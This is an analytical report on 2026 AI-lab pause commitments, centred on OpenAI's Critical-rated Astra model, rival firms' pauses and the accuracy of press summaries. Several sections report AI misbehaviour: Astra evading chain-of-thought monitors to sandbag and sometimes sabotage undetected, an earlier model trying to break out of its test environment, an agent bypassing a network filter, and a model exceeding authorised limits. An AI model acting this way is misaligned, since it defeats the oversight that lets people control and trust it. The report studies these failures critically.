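| 18 August | OpenAI discloses the two-week pause and says its largest planned run of reinforcement learning is still on hold |
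| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release Astra |

OpenAI disclosed the danger quickly, publishing *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it decided that it could not rule out the Critical level. But OpenAI gave outsiders much less time to examine its decision to release the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company declined on 1 September to give a specific date for the broad release, which began two days later.

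The evidence that Astra was Critical includes a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra had probably seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

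OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

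One of the two descriptions of a Critical model requires exploiting flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems. To its credit, OpenAI did not argue that success against a browser and an operating system fell short of this description, though it could have.

### Whether OpenAI complied

Once Astra was Critical, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. It also required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development as well as before release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI directly addresses the second requirement but doesn't mention the requirement to halt. It describes narrower measures. OpenAI says it paused certain training for two weeks, including some for Astra, held back some larger runs for longer, and "delayed parts of Astra's development and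 release" while it strengthened its protections.

If the duty to halt began on 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI complied without having to halt, because it had already specified what the safeguards must achieve. They had to prevent attackers from using Astra against well-protected targets, and to detect and contain dangerous actions by the model. OpenAI had also tightened security during development by encrypting saved copies of the model, isolating risky work from the internet, monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and making new versions pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company.

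The framework also gives some support for a partial stop. According to the system card, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules until it complied. In the framework, OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to recommend safety measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and pausing only the work that fails the rules fits that description well.

If the duty began when Astra acquired the ability, rather than on the date OpenAI gave for its finding, OpenAI probably did not comply. Astra was probably already Critical, or close to it, in early August. A separate rule in the framework covers models that OpenAI expects to reach that level and requires extra safeguards but no halt. OpenAI seems to have followed that rule, since it extended its monitoring to all tool use by Astra after the finding of 7 August.

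OpenAI could have breached the halt itself only before it specified the new safeguards. It had defined at least some of its stronger security requirements by 18 August, when it wrote that some training and testing of Astra met them while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. The period in doubt is therefore short, perhaps a week or two. But OpenAI has not said when it considered a Critical standard complete, or whether all development stopped until then.

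The restart on 28 August raises the same doubt. OpenAI resumed the large run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's framework allowed this if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, but otherwise required a halt.

It is hard to say whether they did, because nobody had published a Critical standard to check them against. The framework's appendix gives examples only for the High level, and the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote the requirements while preparing to release the model. The word "specified" allows this, but a standard fixed in advance would have prevented OpenAI from fitting the requirements to the safeguards it already had.

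### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

To release Astra, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that used jailbreaks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. As further protection, classifiers screen conversations, and eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release refuses more advanced tasks such as writing proof-of-concept attacks. At first, only a group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

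OpenAI also needed protection against the model acting on its own. It designed a test, informed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a model could break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

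Astra's monitoring results are harder to reconcile with the framework. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over this reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

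The framework says that if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, for example by deceiving the systems that monitor it, the case for those safeguards has to be "robust to the discovered capability". OpenAI replies that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when told to, and that it is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. Those are reasonable grounds for thinking the risk is lower, but they depend on the model behaving well, and monitoring was supposed to provide protection if it didn't.

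A model's ability to underperform on purpose also matters for the other Critical thresholds. OpenAI ran four tests related to Critical biological capability, and Astra scored below the warning score on all of them. For example, it scored at most 0.45 at predicting how well certain bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, against a warning score of 0.75. OpenAI set three of the warning scores partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them is difficult. It tested versions of Astra trained not to refuse, but these could still have done badly on purpose. There is no evidence that they did.

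Releasing a Critical model was not in itself a breach of either version of OpenAI's framework. The original, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, allowed the release only of models that scored "medium" or below, but that score took safeguards into account. In 2025 OpenAI replaced this method, which it now calls flawed, with an assessment of each safeguard.

OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its framework, mainly because the framework let OpenAI write the Critical standard and judge whether it had met that standard. It is much less clear that the company did what an ordinary reader would expect from a promise to "halt further development". OpenAI began the release less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it continued some development in the meantime.

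### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

The two-week pause was probably not a response to the Critical clause either. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI dates the pause to the period after the attack on Hugging Face, and the system card dates the concern about Astra's level slightly later. The attack involved another unreleased model, according to Axios.

After an incident like this, the framework required OpenAI to check the evidence that its safeguards weren't working and to review whether they were sufficient. It did not require a pause, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, and restored them one by one.

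OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August it said it was using smaller runs to check the model's behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It restarted the run ten days later, saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It did not say how much evidence of alignment would have been enough, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was.

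OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Under its new procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if the monitoring system raises its highest alert and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is stricter than the framework's rule for Critical models because staff are expected to pause when they are unsure, but OpenAI can change the procedure at any time.

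OpenAI may also have broken its framework before the July attack. The framework requires safeguards against the misbehaviour of a model rated High in cybersecurity before OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale. OpenAI admits that its monitoring did not cover all work with tools at the time. It also believes that the safeguards it used in its products would have prevented the attack, which implies that they were not protecting the test. If the model was High and a large test counts as internal deployment, OpenAI fell short of its own requirement. It could fairly reply that running a test is different from deploying a model.

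Despite the August measures, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a pause on all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

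This pause is more likely than the August one to have followed from a written condition. Astra was officially Critical by then, so OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards during development. If it concluded that an agent could get around them, stopping was a natural way to comply. But OpenAI may also have stopped just because the incidents alarmed it. Any duty to pause would also have been easy for OpenAI to end, since it lasted only until the company felt confident.

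A week later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. If OpenAI rated the model High or Critical, dropping the release would be an ordinary application of the framework, which forbids release until safeguards are sufficient. A test result seems to have affected a release more directly here than in any other case, though the evidence comes from press reports and includes no measure of how badly the model did.

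### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had reported that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Neither scenario in which its policy can require a delay had been shown to apply, so Anthropic was using the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April. Its six-week postponement of a training run in November was also discretionary.

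Meta's reasons are the least clear. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He did not link the delay to either threshold in Meta's framework, and in the same remarks he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

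Most of these pauses followed an embarrassing incident or a worrying test, and those with a known length lasted weeks. They show that a company will sometimes accept a short delay when it can see a problem and has a plan to fix it. The written commitments also cover much harder cases, in which the safeguards might take a year and the danger is still uncertain, but none of the companies has publicly paused in such a case.

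The public record also leaves out the cases that would count most against the companies. To take a hypothetical example, if written conditions had required a pause 20 times, and companies had paused and announced it five times but quietly continued the other 15, the public would see five pauses and no violations. Embedded evaluators may eventually make undisclosed violations easier to detect, but nearly everything known about the 2026 cases comes from the companies or from people they chose to talk to.

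### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should limit how fast they improve their most advanced models. He warned that rogue AI agents could otherwise take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a dire warning about the technology. The heads of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

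| Person | Statement of support | Commitment made at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI development "needs to be paced" | Access for embedded evaluators, whatever rivals do |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "we need to pace the frontier" | The same access for evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay points towards "the right path forward" | None |

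Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision could be costly, but it doesn't limit how fast OpenAI develops its models.

The four executives' replies do not support Berkowitz's conclusion that they had "vowed to limit themselves". None of them named a maximum rate of progress, a model that the company would delay, or a test result that would make it stop, and Musk, for example, could have continued working as before without breaking any promise.

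Altman's explanation makes OpenAI's support for pacing less demanding than it sounds. According to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, he said that pacing does not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring take significant resources. A company could pace itself in this sense for years without pausing, and OpenAI was already pacing itself by using a substantial amount of computing power for monitoring.

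Amodei was more specific about what a slowdown would require, but most of his plan depends on other people. He wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the US government and other democracies. He then listed possible agreements with authoritarian governments, from the most feasible to the least:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons;
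2. tests of models before release, possibly under a global standards body;
3. a "speed limit" on AI systems that build better versions of themselves;
4. a substantial limit on the overall rate of AI development, or even a pause.

He also set a limit on how much democracies should slow down alone. If US companies slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, he wrote, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. This resembles the first scenario in Anthropic's policy, where a required delay can last only about as long as the company's lead.

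Others doubted that the plan was workable or desirable. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute called the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in present conditions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, objected to letting a few powerful companies from one country set the rules under an exemption from competition law. Cohere would probably be outside that group, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the objection doesn't depend on that interest. Companies that agree to limit the speed of AI development could also use the limit to keep newcomers out.

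David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know the appeal was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. Altman had already said that OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before acting on safety. OpenAI's broad pause two weeks later was a response to its own security failures, so it hardly meets the challenge. Anthropic's November delay comes closer because the company announced it without citing an incident or waiting for its rivals. However, the delay applies to one training run and may last only six weeks.

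## How to summarise a commitment without changing its strength

Many people learned of Anthropic's November delay from headlines such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which mentions only release. The article, a CNN report, said that Anthropic had also pushed back the early training of its next model by six weeks and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Someone who read only the headline might have assumed that training was going ahead as planned. For anyone worried about theft or about use inside the company, the delay to training matters more than the delay to release.

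A summary of a commitment is fair if what it leaves out doesn't change what a reader would expect the company to do.

### How reporters described Anthropic's old promise

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, reporters had to explain in a few sentences the promise it was dropping and the one that replaced it, and they made mistakes about both.

The news site Semafor overstated Anthropic's old policy when it wrote that, if AI reached a threshold, the company would stop training it unless it could be "certain" that the AI would be safe. Anthropic's standard was to keep risks below "acceptable levels". A company can accept a small remaining risk, but it can hardly ever be certain that there is none.

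In the same short item, Semafor also understated the commitment, describing it as a pledge to pause if the capability of Anthropic's models "far outstripped safety research". The 2023 wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, called for a temporary pause in training if scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". That wording has no "far", so a small shortfall was enough. The trigger also depended on what Anthropic had put in place, not on the state of safety research, and a company might know how to protect a model without having done so.

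Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), a short summary of a report in TIME, described the old promise as a pledge never to train "an AI system" unless Anthropic could "guarantee" beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. "Guarantee" exaggerates in the same way as "certain". Leaving out the capability threshold exaggerates further, because the pledge as worded would have covered even the chess program that Anthropic placed at level 1. A reader posted a more careful passage below the item, saying that the policy had "categorically barred" Anthropic from training models above a certain level without appropriate safety measures. This passage includes the threshold, but "categorically" implies that there were no exceptions, and the policy had an escape clause about rivals.

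Overstating Anthropic's old promise can make the decision to drop it look more reasonable. If the policy had required certainty, nobody could have met it, and abandoning it would have been common sense. The actual standard was vague but possible to meet, at least for some models, so the decision to abandon it is more debatable.

### How they described the new one

Unlike Semafor and PC Gamer, TIME included the competitor condition in its report, which Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) dates to 24 February. TIME wrote that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is a reasonable summary of a complicated clause, but it differs from Anthropic's version 3.0 in four ways, some of which make the commitment sound stronger and others weaker.

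TIME's sentence overstates the promise in two ways. It has no equivalent of "highly capable", so it seems to cover any risky model, but under version 3.0 the duty applied only if Anthropic had, or would soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also requires only that the leaders think Anthropic is ahead, whereas the policy requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model.

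TIME's condition about risk understates the commitment. In TIME's version, Anthropic has to delay if its leaders believe the risk is significant. Under the policy, once the other conditions hold, Anthropic has to delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If nobody knows how dangerous the model is, Anthropic can continue under TIME's version, but under the policy it must wait because it can't yet make that argument. TIME's sentence also mentions only development, while the policy covers deployment too.

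When Slashdot condensed TIME's sentence, it changed "if" to "only if", writing that the policy commits Anthropic to delaying development "only if" it considers itself to be leading and believes catastrophic risks are significant. This could mean that Anthropic promised to delay in that situation and made no promise about others, which is wrong because Anthropic also has to delay if all its close rivals are well protected and it is not. It could also mean that Anthropic promised not to delay in any other situation, which is worse because Anthropic never promised to keep developing.

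Slashdot also wrote that the new policy commits Anthropic to matching or surpassing competitors' safety efforts, which sounds like a general duty. Anthropic promised to match competitors' overall risk reduction only when all its close rivals are well protected.

PC Gamer reported that Anthropic had removed explicit references to "pausing" in favour of softer language. This is nearly right about the wording. Version 3.0 does contain the word "paused", in a sentence PC Gamer quotes, but Anthropic used it there to explain why pausing alone could backfire. However, the article wrongly treated the change in wording as the removal of the commitment. Anthropic had replaced "pause" with "delay" and still had some duty to hold back a model, which readers would not learn from the article. Anyone checking whether a policy has a pause commitment should therefore also search for "delay", "halt", "suspend",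 "withhold" and "restrict", and then look for sentences about when the company may proceed.

PC Gamer made a smaller error when it said Anthropic would publish updates to a "Frontier Safety Framework". Anthropic's new document is called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's policy, so readers who look up the name could find the wrong company's document.

Another phrase in the same appendix is easy to apply to the wrong situation. Anthropic "will not necessarily delay" when a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt cheaply. The policy would not support a summary that applied the phrase to competitors with weaker safeguards. Such a summary would still often be right about the outcome, because a close rival with weak safeguards does usually free Anthropic from any duty to delay. But if that rival were far behind, Anthropic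 might have clear evidence that it was in the lead and have to delay. In that case the summary would understate the promise.

### Six recurring errors

The examples in the table are invented, to show each error by itself.

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a condition | "Anthropic will delay if it is in the lead" | Overstates the promise, which covers only models past the threshold for automated research |
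| Turning "if" into "only if" | "Anthropic will delay only if it is in the lead" | Understates it by hiding the duty to match well-protected rivals |
| Turning no promise to pause into a promise not to pause | "Anthropic has said it will not pause alone" | Rules out something Anthropic remains free to do, and did in November |
| Merging development with deployment | "OpenAI will stop work on any model that reaches its High level" | Overstates the promise, since OpenAI must withhold the model but may keep training it |
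| Presenting a recommendation as a duty | "Anthropic must have level-four security before it automates research" | Overstates the promise, since Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry and has not committed to it alone |
| Citing a superseded version | "OpenAI will deploy only models that score 'medium' or lower" | Describes a rule that OpenAI has replaced |

Dropping a condition that governs when the company may resume has the opposite effect, and makes the promise look weaker.

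Of these, a promise not to pause is the easiest to read into an accurate quotation. Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic "didn't really feel" it made sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors were blazing ahead. He was explaining why Anthropic would not bind itself in advance. Someone could easily shorten this to "Anthropic will not stop unless its rivals do", and readers of that summary would have expected no delay in November.

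The layout of Anthropic's policy makes it easy to mistake a recommendation for a duty. For each kind of danger, one column sets out Anthropic's own plans, which use "we will", and the next sets out its recommendations for the industry, which use "a frontier developer should". For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic "expects" to meet the industry recommendation continuously but says it cannot guarantee this, and a summary should keep that as an expectation. The recommendations become more binding in the scenario where Anthropic leads, because the argument it needs before continuing must broadly follow them, so calling them "only recommendations" can also be wrong.

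Writers are especially likely to rely on a superseded version when a policy changes every few months. Anthropic listed version 3.3 as the newest on its policy page on 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect six weeks later. Some changes redefine familiar terms. In version 3.0, a "highly capable" model was one that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development or AI, although Anthropic planned to assess only AI research for the time being. In version 3.4, the definition refers only to the threshold for automated AI research and development. A writer who copied the broader definition from a February article would now describe a promise that could cover more models than the current one does. PC Gamer's remark about missing references to pausing would also be false of Anthropic's current text, which says the company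 would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the three scenarios.

A summary can also change a commitment by turning a condition about what the developer believes into one about what is true. Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary by thezvi, restates this as a "promise to stop if they no longer could build it safely". If safe AI became impossible and Anthropic's leaders failed to notice, they would break the promise in thezvi's version by continuing, but Amodei's own words would not yet require them to stop. Thezvi clearly saw this difference, since he goes on to ask why Amodei thinks he would notice, but a reader who saw only the quoted phrase would miss it.

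These errors are just as common in reports of what companies have done. The Press Trust of India's September headline was "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs". OpenAI had announced a pause on training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. The headline omits evaluation and use, which makes the pause look smaller. But it is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether "with tools" also applies to training. If it does, OpenAI could have continued to train these models without tools, and the headline makes the training pause look bigger by omitting that limit.

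A single word can greatly change how broad a pause sounds. The headline and opening sentence of *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) limit the pause to "some" training. The next sentence drops the "some" and says that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic had paused only some of its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The article introduced the pause correctly, but anyone who quoted the later sentence by itself would suggest a much broader halt.

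### What experiments have found about AI summaries

Many people now ask chatbots to summarise documents like these. Two experiments have measured how often AI systems drop the limits on a claim. Neither used company policies, but the errors are similar.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten language models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers then checked for three changes:

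- dropping a limit on whom a result covers, such as turning a finding about the patients in a trial into one about patients in general;
- changing a past result into a present fact;
- turning a description into advice.

In one example, a trial found that a drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo. Shortening "a highly capable model, with clear evidence about competitors" to "dangerous AI" drops conditions in much the same way.

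ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions, while Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. The researchers also compared AI summaries of the full articles with expert summaries written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

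That last figure is easy to overstate. In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee describe the AI summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 30 percent of the experts' summaries had contained one, to use an invented figure, the odds would be 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 2.08, which is a probability of 68 percent. The AI summaries would then be a little more than twice as likely to generalise, which is still a large difference.

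On average, the odds of a broad generalisation were 1.9 times as high when the models were told to avoid inaccuracies as when they were simply asked for a summary. The share of medical abstracts that gained a broad generalisation when summarised rose from 26 to 67 percent for DeepSeek but fell from 11 to 4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lowering the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, to zero cut the odds by 76 percent.

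These results have limits. The researchers tested the newest of these models in March 2025, and they counted any broader wording as an overgeneralisation even if the evidence justified it. The human writers were experts addressing other experts, so the comparison doesn't show that AI systems are less careful than journalists, who have stronger reasons to make a finding sound exciting.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that the problem persists in longer reports by newer systems. The study tested seven AI systems that search for documents and write reports with citations, and extracted about 5,700 conclusions from their reports. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. An automated judge then compared the conclusion with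 this evidence and scored it from 1 to 5, where 3 or above meant the conclusion was materially stronger than the evidence allowed.

At least 22 percent of every system's conclusions reached that score on every set of questions. Gemini Deep Research did worst, at 85 to 93 percent. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 and Sol 5.6 did best, at 22 to 32 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 was in between, at 45 to 54 percent. The scores depend on an AI system's judgement, and an agent looking for limitations will probably find some that a sensible summary could omit. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

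The study also suggests that incomplete reading is one cause. Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce the problem. This matters for pause commitments because their conditions are often spread across a document. Anthropic's appendix on competitors uses the term "highly capable", but the section on external review defines it and refers to a third section for the threshold. An AI system that had read only the appendix could report the promise fluently without having seen which models it covers.

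Asking an AI system to list each part of a promise with the exact words that support it is probably safer than asking for an accurate summary. Neither study tested this method, but it makes a missing condition easier to notice.

### A test in two directions

One can check a summary by working from the summary to the policy and then back again.

1. **Support.** Take each part of the summary and find the words in the current policy that support it. Any part without support needs to be changed or removed.
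2. **Prediction.** Imagine someone who has read only the summary. Ask what that person would expect the company to owe in three situations, and compare the answers with the policy.

The first test catches claims that are false or too strong, such as Semafor's "certain", but it cannot catch omissions. The second test does, as with "Anthropic promises to delay AI development and deployment". The policy supports every word of that summary, but a reader would expect delays in many cases where Anthropic hasn't committed to them.

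The three situations should be one where the duty clearly applies, one where a single condition is missing, and one where the company doesn't know whether a condition holds. The table uses Anthropic's leading scenario and assumes that nothing else in the policy requires a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic owes under version 3.4 | What a reader of TIME's sentence would expect | What a reader who thinks the duty has gone would expect |
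|---|---|---|---|
| A model crosses the threshold for automated research. There is clear evidence that no rival is close, and nobody knows how dangerous the model is | Delay | Unclear, because the leaders may not think the risk is significant | No delay |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead and its leaders think a new model is very risky. It could help design biological weapons but has not crossed the research threshold | No delay | Delay | No delay |
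| A model crosses the research threshold. The leaders think it is very risky and that they are ahead, but the evidence about one rival is mixed | No delay | Delay | No delay |

A reader relying on TIME's sentence would get two of the three situations wrong and have no clear answer for the third. Someone who took from PC Gamer the idea that the duty has simply gone would get two right, even though TIME's sentence contains far more of the policy. The duty seldom applies, so a reader who always expects no delay will usually be right. The situations must therefore include one in which the duty applies, and a summary that gets that one wrong should fail even if it gets the others right.

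The same method works for other companies, using different situations. An invented summary might read "OpenAI will stop developing any model that becomes too dangerous". If a model reaches the Critical level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, a reader would correctly expect a halt. If it reaches only the High level, the reader would probably still expect a halt, but OpenAI may continue training. If another developer has already released a Critical model without comparable safeguards, the reader would not know that OpenAI might be able to lower its own safeguards.

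### One clause at three lengths

The following summaries all describe Anthropic's promise for when it is in the lead, as it stands in version 3.4.

**One sentence:**

> Anthropic promises to delay development and release if it has, or is about to have, AI that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and also has clear evidence that no rival is close. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it is well ahead.

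This summary is long for a single sentence, but each part affects a prediction. It has to keep the kind of model, the evidence about rivals, the promise to act, both stages of work, and the two ways the delay can end. It replaces "highly capable" with a description because most readers would apply that phrase to any impressive model. It refers to AI progress rather than researchers' productivity because Anthropic clarified in April that doubling productivity would not be enough. It can leave out the other scenarios only because it uses "if", since "only if" would make a claim about them too.

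A headline has no room for all this detail, but it can avoid implying that the duty has disappeared. "Anthropic replaces pause pledge with narrower promise to delay" would have been accurate in February, though it omits when Anthropic must delay.

**Three sentences:**

> Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, requires the company to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, AI that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have the same. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic judges all of this itself. It must also delay if every close competitor is well protected and it is not. It may pause in other cases, but it has not promised to.

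A three-sentence summary has room for the version and date, who decides, and the difference between what Anthropic has to do and what it may do. A writer who needs to shorten it should cut the end of the final sentence before cutting the second sentence. Without the second sentence, readers would expect a delay to continue until the model was safe, however close competitors came.

**A table row:**

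| Company and version | Trigger | Evidence required | Action | Stage | What ends the duty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4, July 2026: in the lead | Has or will soon have a model past the threshold for automated AI research, and no competitor will soon have one | Clear evidence about competitors | Must delay as needed | Development and deployment | Strong argument that risk is contained, or Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

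A row can leave out connecting words if the headings make their meaning clear. Here, "must" should stay in the action column, because "delay" alone could describe either a duty or an option. The trigger needs its "and", because a list separated by commas or line breaks doesn't show whether one condition is enough. Anthropic's duty to match well-protected rivals should have its own row. If it shared a row with the duty to delay, a reader could think that Anthropic has to delay only if it is ahead of its rivals and has worse safeguards than they do.

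In a table like this, a column headed "Will it pause?" with "yes" or "no" in each cell would mislead readers. For Anthropic, "yes" would suggest a delay in all three test situations and "no" would suggest a delay in none, but a delay is due in only one. If there is room for only two or three words, "in narrow circumstances" is more accurate than either.
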